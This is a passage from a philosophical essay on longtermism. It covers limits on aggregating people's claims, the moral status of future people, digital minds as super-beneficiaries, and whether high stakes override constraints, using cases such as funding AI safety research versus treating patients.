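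Suppose next that we can save either one person from death or ten people from paralysis in all four limbs. The three main views of aggregation give different combinations of answers:

| View | One death or many delays | One death or ten cases of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Prevent the delays, if there are enough | Prevent the paralysis |
| Partial aggregation | Prevent the death | Prevent the paralysis |
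| No aggregation | Prevent the death | Prevent the death |

The best-known theory that restricts adding up different people's complaints is the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that, for Scanlon, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, not because it lowers total wellbeing. We compare their complaints in pairs, one from each side. If one person faces death and a hundred face headaches, we make a hundred comparisons, and the complaint about death is stronger in every one. Comparing complaints in pairs respects the separateness of persons.

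Unlike Taurek, contractualists can still allow or require a rescuer to save the larger group when the claims on each side are equally strong. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, even lists Scanlon among those who allow some adding up of claims.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, wants to explain two common judgements. Many people think we should save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His rule has five steps, which *On Limited Aggregation* sets out:

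1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off he or she would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against being bedridden 60, and a claim against a short delay 0.00001. Suppose also that we add up only relevant claims, meaning those at least half as strong as the strongest claim competing with them. Two people's claims against being bedridden then outweigh one person's claim against death, since 60 + 60 = 120. The claims of a hundred million passengers against a short delay would total 1,000, but we don't add them because each is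 too weak to be relevant to a death.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes sympathy as the basis for the cut-off. On this view, a claim counts if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid being bedridden for life, but not with someone who would do so to avoid a headache. Mann (2026) also defends a view of this kind as a middle ground between adding all claims and adding none.

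### Ten patients and a hundred million people

In Curran's main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. He can instead fund research on the security of artificial intelligence. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all during their lifetimes, and his money would halve that risk.

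- The reduction in risk is 1/1,000,000 − 1/2,000,000 = 1/2,000,000.
- The expected number of lives saved is 100,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 50.

That is five times as many as he would save by treating the patients. The reduction is the same size as in Matheny's asteroid example. The people in Curran's case are alive today, but she uses them as a model for future people because research would help a very large number of them by a very small amount each.

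We can judge Arthur's choice *ex ante*, by how each option changes the prospects of people we could list beforehand. Treatment would take each patient from certain death to almost certain survival. Research would raise each resident's chance of survival by one in two million. A patient's claim is therefore about two million times as strong as a resident's, so if Arthur compares claims in pairs, he must treat the patients.

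On Voorhoeve's rule, the residents could still win if their claims were relevant. Curran proposes a sacrifice test, based on Voorhoeve's idea that we may give our own lives some extra weight, within limits. A smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if someone may refuse to suffer the smaller harm to spare another person the larger. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. No one else is there to help, and crossing carries a very small risk that an unseen car will kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If so, a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain death, and Arthur should not add up the residents' claims.

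Curran reports that some people react differently if Harry has to enter an abstract lottery with the same risk of death, though she gives more weight to the everyday case. A more serious worry is that the test involves only one rescuer. Suppose a child will die unless 100 million people each cross such a road, each with a separate one-in-two-million risk of being killed. About fifty of them would die. The test implies that none of their claims is relevant, but it is hard to believe that they should all cross. This is a reason to look at the likely pattern of deaths as well as each person's prospects.

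### Why it matters that the risk is shared

When we judge a choice *ex post*, we consider the people who would gain or lose once the results are known, even if nobody can identify them in advance. Curran imagines a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease unless given a pill that makes everyone who takes it nauseous. Each person would be better off accepting a one-in-a-million risk of death than taking the pill, so *ex ante* there are a million complaints against handing it out. *Ex post*, we weigh a million complaints about nausea against one about death.

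This way of judging seems to help longtermists. If each resident's risk in Arthur's case were independent of the others', about a hundred people would die without the research and about fifty with it. Arthur could then tell the ten patients that he had let them die to save about fifty other people.

But the risk is not independent, because a single catastrophe would kill everyone. In no possible outcome do fifty people die. The expected number of lives saved is the same in both versions, although what Arthur can expect to happen is quite different:

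| | Independent risks | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research saves anyone | Almost 100% | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Number saved if it does | About 50 | 100,000,000 |
| Expected number saved | 50 | 50 |

Curran therefore counts 100 million possible complaints about death and reduces the strength of each to match the one-in-two-million chance that the research would prevent that death. Each complaint is then as weak ex post as it was ex ante. Arthur cannot tell the patients that he expects to save other people instead, because he will almost certainly save nobody. Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients on both the ex ante and the ex post view, whether we allow partial aggregation or none.

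Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares making a ship with a thousand people aboard 0.1 percentage points less likely to sink with giving a thousand sick people a medicine that cuts each one's separate risk of death by the same amount. Each option saves one person in expectation, but the chance of saving at least one person is 0.1% for the ship and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, for the medicine. Numbers can therefore matter even to people who never add different people's claims together, because a larger number of independent chances makes it more likely that at least one strong claim will be met.

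Moreno also explains why someone who refuses to add up different people's claims might at first favour the far future. So many people will live then that the worst life, and the largest benefit anyone could receive, are probably still to come. But we have to discount those claims by our small chance of affecting those lives, and Moreno thinks preventing extinction is like saving the ship. The next few centuries may be a "sweet spot", when many more people will be alive than now but we can still help them with some confidence.

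Someone could avoid Curran's conclusion by deciding which claims are relevant before discounting them. The residents' claims are about death, so they are clearly relevant to the patients' claims. If we add them first and discount afterwards, 100 million claims at one in two million come to 50, which is more than ten. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we compared the undiscounted harms, no amount of time saved would be relevant to his death, so we could never allow the flights. This is a good reply, since almost everything we do for convenience puts somebody at a small risk of death.

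### Small benefits that are certain to arrive

Heikkinen shows that the conflict does not depend on uncertainty. In one example, Lisa has a million dollars to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Longtermists who add up all benefits should prefer the foundation. People who reject such adding should save the life, even if they accept that the foundation would do more good overall. If they are right, the longtermist option could be best and still impermissible. (Greaves and MacAskill think that high enough stakes override limits of this kind, which is a separate dispute.)

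Heikkinen thinks humanity's survival may be rather like Lisa's foundation. Coming into existence might be a benefit, but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, so preventing extinction would give moderate benefits to very many people instead of large ones to fewer. Someone who compares claims in pairs might therefore put poverty first even if extinction were easy to prevent. The same reasoning might favour preventing futures with terrible suffering, because the people in them would have very strong claims, though our chance of helping any particular person could still be tiny.

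### Governments and volcanoes

Curran's argument also counts against policies that have nothing to do with the far future. In her chapter on contractualism, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can remove the danger or pay for treatment that will save a patient called Donald, but not both. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but almost certainly saves no one. If Arthur must choose his patients, the government apparently has to choose Donald. Curran admits that this is hard to accept, and suggests two ways an ex post contractualist might avoid it.

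The government could consider its whole programme of disaster prevention instead of a single project. Although each project will probably save nobody, a large enough programme will almost certainly save someone. The size needed depends on how likely the disasters are. With projects like the volcano one, it would take about 9,200 to give a 99% chance of saving a city, assuming that the dangers are independent. If each disaster had a 5% chance of happening, 90 projects would be enough. It would take more than nine million projects like Arthur's research, each with one chance in two million.

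Curran points out two weaknesses in this answer. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a 70% chance of avoiding death gives someone a weaker claim than near-certainty does. Contractualists who compare claims only in pairs would therefore still have to choose Donald, whereas partial aggregation could let the weaker claims add up. Second, judging programmes as a whole can justify useless projects, because a successful programme remains likely to save lives when a useless project is added to it.

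She also suggests that it matters why the chance of success is low. Engineers know that an earthquake-resistant building will protect people if an earthquake comes, and the longer the building stands, the more likely it is to be needed. By contrast, our influence on the far future is uncertain because we do not know whether our plans will work, and waiting longer does not make them more reliable. This distinction is helpful, but longtermist projects fall on both sides of it. An asteroid defence that engineers had tested and could maintain would be more like the building than like a speculative attempt to influence distant events.

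### What each perspective gets wrong

The ex ante and ex post perspectives both have awkward consequences. Heikkinen prefers the ex ante one because of a case from Frick, in which a million children will die unless we vaccinate all of them with one of two vaccines. The first is 99% effective, so about 10,000 children will die, but nobody knows which. The second protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it will kill. The number of deaths is the same, so the two options are equivalent on an ex post view. On an ex ante view, it matters that the gene carriers face certain death with the second vaccine, while every child faces only a 1% risk with the first.

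But an ex ante view can also allow a policy that is certain to kill someone. Suppose a pill would cure a million people's bad headaches but kill exactly one of them, and each would reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for the cure. Ex ante, nobody has a complaint about the policy. If a blood test then showed that the victim would be Nadia, handing out the pill would become wrong, although a death was just as certain before the test. A defender could reply that the policy was a good bet for everyone, including Nadia, until the test.

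A strict ex ante view would also favour saving one known person over any number of people who are sure to die but whom nobody can identify. Heikkinen notes that Frick avoids this by treating the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that make acts right or wrong. This matters in another of Heikkinen's examples, in which Sarah can give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to extremely poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of AI. According to Heikkinen, the most plausible views that restrict adding up claims would require her to help the families, but only if the research does not have overwhelmingly greater expected value. Strong longtermists usually claim that it does, so someone who follows Frick might agree with them.

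Ex post views can forbid what is in everyone's interest beforehand. Each of the million people in the nausea pill case would rather run the risk than take the pill, but on an ex post view that lets the one death outweigh the nausea, we must give the pill to all of them. Curran mentions this kind of problem as a reason for longtermists to be uncomfortable relying on the ex post perspective.

### Denying that the far future could be more important

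Some critics go further than Curran and deny that a small chance of helping the far future could even be *better* than certain help for people now. Wilkinson examines what they must give up if they reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, however large the future is and however good our opportunities to improve it. He assumes, in the critics' favour, that we can help present people for certain, that our chance of improving the far future is at most one in a thousand, and that success will change who is born.

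One of his arguments starts with a case that involves no risk. Suppose that an okay life, which is still worth living, has a wellbeing of 0 and a great life has a wellbeing of 1. We can give Pia, who is alive today, a great life, and Femi and Grace will later have okay lives. Or we can leave Pia with an okay life, and two different people, Hugo and Iris, will later have great lives.

1. If it makes no difference to an outcome's value who has which level of wellbeing, the future with Hugo and Iris is as good as one in which Pia and Femi have great lives and Grace has an okay one.
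2. That outcome is better than giving only Pia a great life, because Femi gains and nobody loses.
3. It is therefore better to help the future than to help Pia.
4. Now replace Hugo's and Iris's certain great lives with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fantastic lives at 2,000, and okay lives otherwise. Their expected wellbeing rises from 1 to 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2, while Pia's stays the same.
5. If a change that improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's is an improvement, the small chance of a fantastic future is better still, and so is better than certain help for Pia.

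A critic could reject the claim in step 1 that identities make no difference, but Wilkinson has another proof that replaces it with the weaker claim that we can always compare outcomes containing the same number of people. A critic could instead deny that a higher expected wellbeing is always better for a person. Wilkinson shows that blocking the argument this way would mean sometimes refusing arbitrarily large gains to avoid an arbitrarily small increase in risk. A critic could also reject the principle behind steps 2 and 5 that, when the same people exist either way, a change that is better for some and worse for nobody is an improvement, or deny that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

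These results make it harder to maintain that longtermism would be false whatever the facts were. But they are about which prospects are better, so someone who thinks the bystander should stop the train even if the outcome is worse can accept them all. The example also gives future people unusually strong individual claims. If we set aside the change in who is born, as Curran does, Hugo and Iris each stand to gain 2 in expectation and Pia only 1. Even someone who compares claims in pairs ex ante could then favour the future. Curran's verdict about real policies depends on those policies offering no future person a comparable expected gain.

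### If the risk fell by a percentage point

Arthur's research reduces each resident's risk by an extremely small amount. Suppose instead that his money would lower the chance of the catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The expected number of lives saved would rise from 50 to a million, and he could still choose to save the ten patients instead.

For someone who allows no aggregation, the verdict stays the same, because each patient's claim is still about a hundred times as strong as each resident's. That would be true even if the country had ten billion people. But the verdict is much harder to accept here than in the original case, since few people would want a government to leave a country with twice the risk of destruction for the sake of ten patients.

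On a partial view, the sacrifice test now gives a different result. Suppose Harry has a 1% chance of being killed if he crosses the road. Anyone who took that risk every day would more likely than not be dead within ten weeks, so it seems that Harry may stay where he is, and the residents' claims pass the test. Curran treats passing the test as necessary for a claim to be relevant, but not sufficient. But if relevance depends on how much extra weight we may give our own lives, as in Voorhoeve's account, the residents' claims should count, and together they are equivalent to a million lives, against ten on the other side.

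Curran's other argument, about what Arthur can say to the patients, still favours treating them, because there is a 99% chance that his money would save nobody. That standard now seems too strict, since Arthur could tell the patients that he had protected each of 100 million people from a serious danger, even though he did not expect the danger to arise. Curran's verdict is therefore persuasive for a reduction of one in two million, but not for one in a hundred unless we reject aggregation altogether. Many public projects fall between the two, and the sacrifice test does not specify exactly when a risk becomes relevant.

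It also matters who is choosing. A reduction of one percentage point could come from 20,000 donations like Arthur's, each of which lowers the risk by one in two million. If we judge the donors separately, each should treat ten patients. Together they then save 200,000 people, but judged as a group they have passed up the chance to save a million in expectation. Curran acknowledges that an ex post view can judge a group of acts differently from each act in the group. Her argument is therefore more convincing as advice to one philanthropist than as a reason for governments to ignore catastrophic risks.

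### Whether anyone can expect to save a future person

Curran's objection, which is based on partial or no aggregation, is to small reductions in risk, whether the initial risk is low or high. She leaves open the possibility that future people's claims might deserve extra weight if they were likely to be very badly off. She also exempts projects that are likely to work. For people who share her doubts about aggregation, it is then an empirical question whether we can reasonably expect any project aimed at the very far future to save a life.

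Heikkinen's clearest candidate is money left in trust for later generations. It could help people with high probability, but only if the trust lasted and its trustees spent the money well. Another candidate is speeding up progress by funding research, health and literacy. If living conditions will keep improving anyway, bringing the improvements forward by five years would make people at each later date somewhat better off. But each person might gain so little that a present patient's claim would still be far stronger. A suitable project would have to be likely to give future people a large benefit. Heikkinen finds it hard to imagine one, because larger benefits in the far future are usually less certain.

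## Whether people who do not yet exist have equal moral status now

Curran grants longtermists that future people have the same claims on us as people alive today. Some philosophers deny that people who do not exist yet can have any claims, while Floris thinks they have weaker ones. In his main example, people today know that climate change will dramatically affect those living two thousand years from now. They could use their resources to limit the damage and prepare for it, but they use them to give themselves trivial benefits instead. Almost everyone would call this wrong. Floris also claims that it wrongs the future people themselves, much as Gwen wrongs Sam when she breaks her promise to water his plants.

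### Owing something to someone who does not exist

The non-existence objection to this claim has four steps:

1. We wrong someone only if we break a duty that we owe to that person.
2. We cannot now owe a duty to someone who does not exist now.
3. The people who will live in two thousand years do not exist now.
4. We therefore cannot wrong them now, though we may still act wrongly.

One common reply is that future people have no rights now but will have them later. Gosseries (2008), in *On Future Generations’ Future Rights*, points out that this reply gives up the requirement that a duty and its matching right exist at the same time. If someone hides a bomb in a school with a timer set for ten years, it may injure a six-year-old who had no rights when the bomber set the timer but has them when the bomb goes off.

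Floris objects that this reply makes wronging depend on luck. Suppose people a hundred years from now solve the climate problem, so that nobody suffers in two thousand years. No right is ever violated, so on this view today's generation has wronged nobody. Floris thinks it has still wronged people, because an act wrongs people if it ignores their claims, however things turn out. This is not obvious in the case of the bomb. If the police removed it after a year, the bomber would still have acted wickedly, but it would be odd to say that he had wronged a child born four years later. A defender of future rights can therefore call the act wrong without finding a victim.

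The choice between these replies also affects equality. If our acts violate rights that people will have later, those people will by then be persons like us, with rights as strong as ours. The philosopher Aaron Griffith's defence of future people's rights leads to the same result. It appeals to eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real. On this view, people in the year 4000 exist, though not at our time, just as people in Peru exist, though not in London. Floris wants future people to have moral status now, so he has to say what gives it to them before they are persons.

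### Expected persons

Floris answers that future people are "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them with the dead. We can carry out a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, so someone need not exist now to be a source of duties. Floris claims only this limited point, and the comparison supports no more, because the dead woman was a particular individual with wishes of her own and the people who will live in the year 4000 have not yet had any.

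Expected persons do not have all the rights of present persons. Floris thinks we cannot stigmatise people in the distant future, for example, because stigma undermines the self-respect of people who live alongside those who look down on them. But he thinks we owe future people a sustainable environment and enough material resources. *The Moral Entitlements of Future Persons* more cautiously proposes that future people now hold entitlements like those in inheritance law, where an heir can have a recognised expectancy before having a right. It finds little support for letting these entitlements override the rights of current people.

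Floris's account has the odd consequence that if an asteroid unexpectedly killed everyone next year, today's generation would still have wronged the people of the year 4000 by choosing trivial benefits, even though those people would never exist. Anyone who agrees with Frick that a person who never exists has no moral status will find this hard to accept.

The account also gives little basis for objecting to deliberate extinction. How likely future people are to exist depends partly on what we decide. If everyone agreed to have no more children, people in the year 4000 would no longer be likely to exist, and so would no longer have the status needed for the decision to wrong them. Floris's view is much better suited to duties about how future people will live than to a duty to ensure that there are any.

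### Duties to whoever comes to exist

The non-identity problem arises even if future people can have claims, because our choices partly determine who they will be. Like Parfit's Risky Policy, a climate policy affects whom people meet and when they have children, so the people who inherit the damaged climate would never have existed if we had limited the damage. If their lives are worth living, they cannot say that our choice made them worse off.

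McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, describes a couple who can either have a child with severe cognitive limitations now or wait some months and have a different child with normal capacities. McMahan thinks they have a strong reason to wait. But if the first child's life would be worth living, being born is not worse for that child than never existing, so he concludes that the reason must be impersonal.

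Rahul Kumar thinks we can explain such cases by what we owe to people. According to Floris, Kumar replies that what we owe to a person depends on what type of being they are, not on which individual they are. A landlord who lets a flat with dangerous wiring wrongs the tenant, whoever that turns out to be, even if the low rent determined who took the flat and the tenant is better off there than in any other flat she could afford. *Navigating Nonidentity* describes a version of this approach in which we wrong a future person if we treat her according to a principle that people of her type could reasonably reject.

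But the tenant would have existed anyway, so she can compare her flat with a safe one she might have lived in. A person in the year 4000 cannot compare her life with a better one under the other policy, because she would not have existed under it. Kumar's critics can say that the complaint he describes belongs to a position that different people might occupy, and that he has redescribed an impersonal reason as a personal one. Still, we can wrong people without making them worse off. Someone who secretly sleeps in my house while I am away and leaves it cleaner than before has wronged me. Kumar's reply is therefore plausible to anyone who thinks that wronging people means failing to respect them, but it will not persuade those who think it requires harm.

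Another strategy relies on the overlap between generations. *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025) defends such arguments in a reply to Gosseries, partly because they reduce the need to appeal to impersonal considerations. We share the world with today's children, who will share it with their own children, and each generation might owe the next the means to meet its duties to the one after. At twenty-five years per generation, people living two thousand years from now are about eighty generations away, and a duty passed down in this way gives them no direct claim against us.

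### The argument for lower status

Floris argues that distant future people have moral status now, but less of it than people alive today. His argument has five steps:

1. Present people have moral status because they are persons, and distant future people have it now because they are expected persons.
2. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters.
3. If one thing is valuable for the sake of another, the second is more valuable than the first, other things being equal.
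4. Being a person therefore confers a higher status than being an expected person.
5. Present people therefore have a higher status now than distant future people do.

He supports the third step with an example. An opportunity to educate a deprived community is valuable because of the education it could lead to, so educating the community is more valuable than having the opportunity.

The inequality is between people's statuses at a single time. Suppose Ada is alive today and Ben will be born in two thousand years. Ada now has a higher status than Ben. When Ben is alive, he will have the same status Ada has today, and a higher status than people who have not yet been born by then.

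Even if future people have lower moral status, their rights can still outweigh those of people alive today, because the strength of a right also depends on how much is at stake. Floris makes a comparison with animals, noting that someone who thinks humans have a higher status than dogs can still think it worse to cause a dog great pain than to cause a human very slight pain. In the climate case, severe damage to future people likewise outweighs trivial benefits to people today.

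Floris then changes the case so that the same resources would help people alive today who have long been unable to get enough food. He thinks present people should come first if the interests on each side are equally weighty.

He concludes that his view is compatible with moderate but not strong longtermism. Future people have many rights against us, some of which override less important rights of our own, so helping them can be a key moral priority. But it cannot be the most important one if equally serious claims of present people come first.

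This conclusion also depends on how we combine people's claims. Suppose that a present person's right is twice as strong as a future person's, and that we can save either a hundred people now or a thousand later from equally serious hunger. If we add up the claims, those of the hundred total 200 and those of the thousand total 1,000, so we should help the future people. With 10¹⁴ future people, even a very large difference in status would then hardly matter. If we compare claims only in pairs, a slight difference in status is enough to put the hundred first, whatever the numbers. If we allow partial aggregation, as Voorhoeve does, claims half as strong could still be relevant and add up. Floris's inequality therefore rules out strong longtermism only when combined with a strict limit on aggregation. It also concerns duties and rights, so it does not affect the axiological claim that most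 of the value at stake lies in the far future.

### Whether derived importance is lesser importance

Floris considers the objection that his third step fails because a suspenseful plot can give a novel its value without being more valuable than the novel. He replies that his principle applies only when one thing is valued for the sake of another, and that nobody values a novel for the sake of its plot.

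Even in such cases, the principle is doubtful. A £50 book token gets all its value from the books it can buy, but if every shop is certain to accept it, it is worth as much as £50 of books. An opportunity to provide education may be worth less than education mainly because no education may result. This suggests that future people's claims might be weaker because we are unsure whether they will exist, not because their present status is derived. A climate policy also protects future people once they are persons, so it is unclear why their status before then should determine how strong their claims are.

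If uncertainty is the reason, status might vary with the probability that people will exist. Floris leaves this open, and both options have drawbacks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone will be alive at some date, and that if people are alive then, a policy would save a million of them from a serious illness. The expected number of people it helps is 500,000. If the same 50% also halves each person's status, the uncertainty is counted twice, and the policy counts for no more than helping 250,000 people today.

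The other option is a threshold, with equal status for everyone who is likely enough to exist. This avoids counting the uncertainty twice, but it can give improbable people no status at all. A demolition crew must check a building even if there is only a 1% chance that someone is inside, so it is hard to see why we should owe nothing to someone who has a 1% chance of living near a nuclear waste site. A threshold would also affect the case for strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill based their figure of 10¹⁸ future lives on a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation across the Solar System, and people that unlikely could hardly count as expected persons. The threshold would then limit what we owe the far future more than the difference in status would.

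### How the view differs from discounting

According to Floris, Simon Caney objects that denying future people equal status counts them for less just because they exist in the future. Floris answers with a distinction that Joseph Heath draws in defence of discounting. Heath claims that future welfare has less value now than it will have when it arrives, not that it matters less than present welfare. Floris makes a similar claim about status, and adds that existing does not itself raise anyone's status but is only necessary for being a person, which does.

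His view also has milder effects than ordinary discounting, because the passage of time does not itself reduce anyone's status. Later people may still have lower status if they are less likely to exist.

The reply to Caney is less convincing when two people differ only in when they live. Suppose we must choose whether a chemical leak blinds a five-year-old today or another five-year-old in ten years, and we know that the second child will be born. Floris writes about the distant future, but his argument applies to anyone who does not exist yet, so it favours the child who is alive today. The second child will have the same capacities and suffer the same injury. She will be our equal by the time she goes blind, but that will be too late to affect our choice. Caney's complaint seems justified here, even though Floris does not treat time itself as a reason to favour the first child.

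### Beings who might outrank us

Floris assumes that future people will be our equals once they exist. If status depends on capacities, future beings with much greater capacities than ours might have a higher status than we do. Under his principle, their status would then be lower today than it will be later, but we could not infer from the principle whether it is lower than ours today.

Allen Buchanan doubts that any moral status is higher than that of a person. According to Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan thinks people have this status because they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. On his view, as on Muders's account of dignity, greater ability does not raise the status of anyone who already qualifies. Buchanan therefore expects that improving someone's reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being.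 Some philosophers reject equality even among people now alive. Nulty (2026), in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, argues that moral status can differ because some people have a much more robust sense of themselves over time.

McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Most people who think it wrong to sacrifice an innocent person for others would make an exception if the stakes were very high. McMahan supposes that killing one innocent person is permissible if it is the only way to save about a thousand from murder. He finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might then justify killing one of us, and that it might take saving 2,000 of us to justify killing a supra-person.

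McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvements in the capacities we already have. But he thinks that combined improvements could produce new capacities, just as self-consciousness emerged from simpler abilities in our animal ancestors. A supra-person might, for example, directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from his or her own point of view. McMahan admits that this speculation proves nothing, but he finds the idea of a single threshold, with all of us above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true".

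Agar explains how a higher status could be consistent with equality among people today. A language school may put everyone with moderate Spanish in the same class, although some know more than others, and still have an advanced class. Similarly, differences within the human range might not affect status, while much larger ones would. Buchanan asks why nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the higher status. Agar answers that if qualifying requires a certain kind of reasoning, beings who lack that reasoning could not fully understand it. This would explain our ignorance, but Agar accepts that we would be equally unable to describe a higher status if none existed.

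He argues that we should avoid creating such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no obligation to bring those needs into existence. People who share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people can accept this more easily than totalists, who could regard these beings as the best thing we might create.

### Greater claims without higher status

Buchanan's threshold would not protect us from beings who have the same status as us but much more at stake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", and one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". They focus on super-beneficiaries because their possibility is less controversial. They assume that suitably designed computer systems could be conscious. A digital mind might think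 thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. It might also need far fewer resources. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also counts easy copying as a way to create super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses one being whose claim outweighs a human's with a group whose claims do so together. The difference matters to anyone who limits when claims may be added together. If a single mind would gain a thousand years of life from resources that would give a human one year, it has the stronger claim even when we compare claims only in pairs. A thousand minds that would each gain a year have the stronger case only if we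 may add up their claims or let the number of claimants break ties.

Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would give them all the resources and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful. Ordinary egalitarian policies could also leave humans with very little. If every digital mind received the same basic income as a human, and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live.

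Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. The arrangement would be hard to keep in place once digital minds far outnumber us, and it must also be fair to them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They therefore ask whether we would accept similar rules for humans. If people could have a baby every few minutes, for instance, societies would probably limit births, so limits on copying digital minds need not be discriminatory. Designing digital minds to want humans to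 keep their share is harder to justify, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to hold particular attitudes.

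## Whether high stakes override what is owed to individuals

Someone can accept that the far future contains most of the value at stake and still deny that we must put it first. Most people believe in constraints, which forbid acts such as killing a patient for his organs even when those acts would produce better results. They also believe in prerogatives, which permit us not to bring about the best results when doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us. Longtermists who want to say what people *ought* to do therefore need an argument that deals with both.

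### From "best" to "ought"

Greaves and MacAskill offer one in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its main premise is a principle with three conditions:

- The axiological stakes are very high, so that some options are far better than others.
- There are no serious constraints against choosing the better options.
- Any prerogatives not to choose them are comparatively minor.

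When all three conditions hold, we ought to choose an option that is near-best overall. The pair's other premise is that the most important decisions people now face meet these conditions. They already hold that, in such decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. They conclude that in these decisions we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

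Suppose a donor has decided to give away $1,000. Malaria nets would save 0.25 lives, while work on AI risks would save a thousand in expectation, even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future's size. She would give the same amount either way and wrong nobody, so the principle requires her to fund the work on AI. But she might think that AI has only a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. Her $1,000 would then save 0.01 lives in expectation, fewer than the nets would. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of estimates unreasonable, but admit that the question is contentious.

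The principle is modest enough that someone can accept it and still think that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save her own child. In its support, Greaves and MacAskill point out that in wartime we expect people to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. They also note the common objection that Kant ignored how much can be at stake when he held that we must not lie even to save a friend's life.

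They think the principle applies most clearly to choosing a career or deciding where to give a fixed sum. It is harder to apply to how much to give in total, because a large enough sacrifice might fall under a major prerogative.

### Whether larger totals give stronger reasons

Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* criticises an earlier wording of the principle, on which constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. If "high" means high enough to outweigh them, the principle is true by definition but doesn't help to decide any particular case. If it means only that a great deal of value is at stake, Mogensen thinks the principle is false.

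His main case comes from Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers would miss the match.

Mogensen rejects the reply that freeing Jones also has the better outcome by imagining a series of choices. It would be better to spare a large number of people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones. It would be better still to spare a much larger number of people a pain slightly milder than that. If we continue in this way, we eventually reach a crowd of viewers whose spoiled evenings are together worse than Jones's suffering. This argument assumes that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

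A similar series might seem to prove that we *ought* to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen answers that "ought" does not carry over in this way, and borrows a case from Frick and Kamm in which a train is heading for five people:

1. We ought to divert the train towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five.
2. We ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop the train but leave the person with a life barely worth living.
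3. It is not true that we ought to divert the train rather than push the person. Both save the five, and the person is better off injured than dead.

If "ought" carried over from one comparison to the next, the first two judgements would imply that we should divert the train rather than push. Someone who rejects that conclusion already has a reason unrelated to Jones to think that what we ought to do can differ from what is best.

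The newer wording of the principle still faces the objection. Leaving Jones in pain would break no constraint against harming him, and freeing him would require no personal sacrifice from us. With enough viewers, all three conditions hold, so the principle requires us to let the match go on. To avoid this, Greaves and MacAskill would need a further exemption for strong individual claims, and that exemption might also cover a patient who will die without treatment. Heikkinen traces the conflict between longtermism and limits on aggregation to the same principle.

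Chappell doubts that what we ought to do can differ so easily from what is best. He finds it incoherent to think both that we ought to do something and that we ought to hope we fail. If the match continuing really is the better outcome, it seems that Jones's rescuer should hope the switch jams. Mogensen's supporters could answer that such a hope would be monstrous. But then we should neither bring about the better outcome nor hope for it, and it is hard to see what calling it better would mean.

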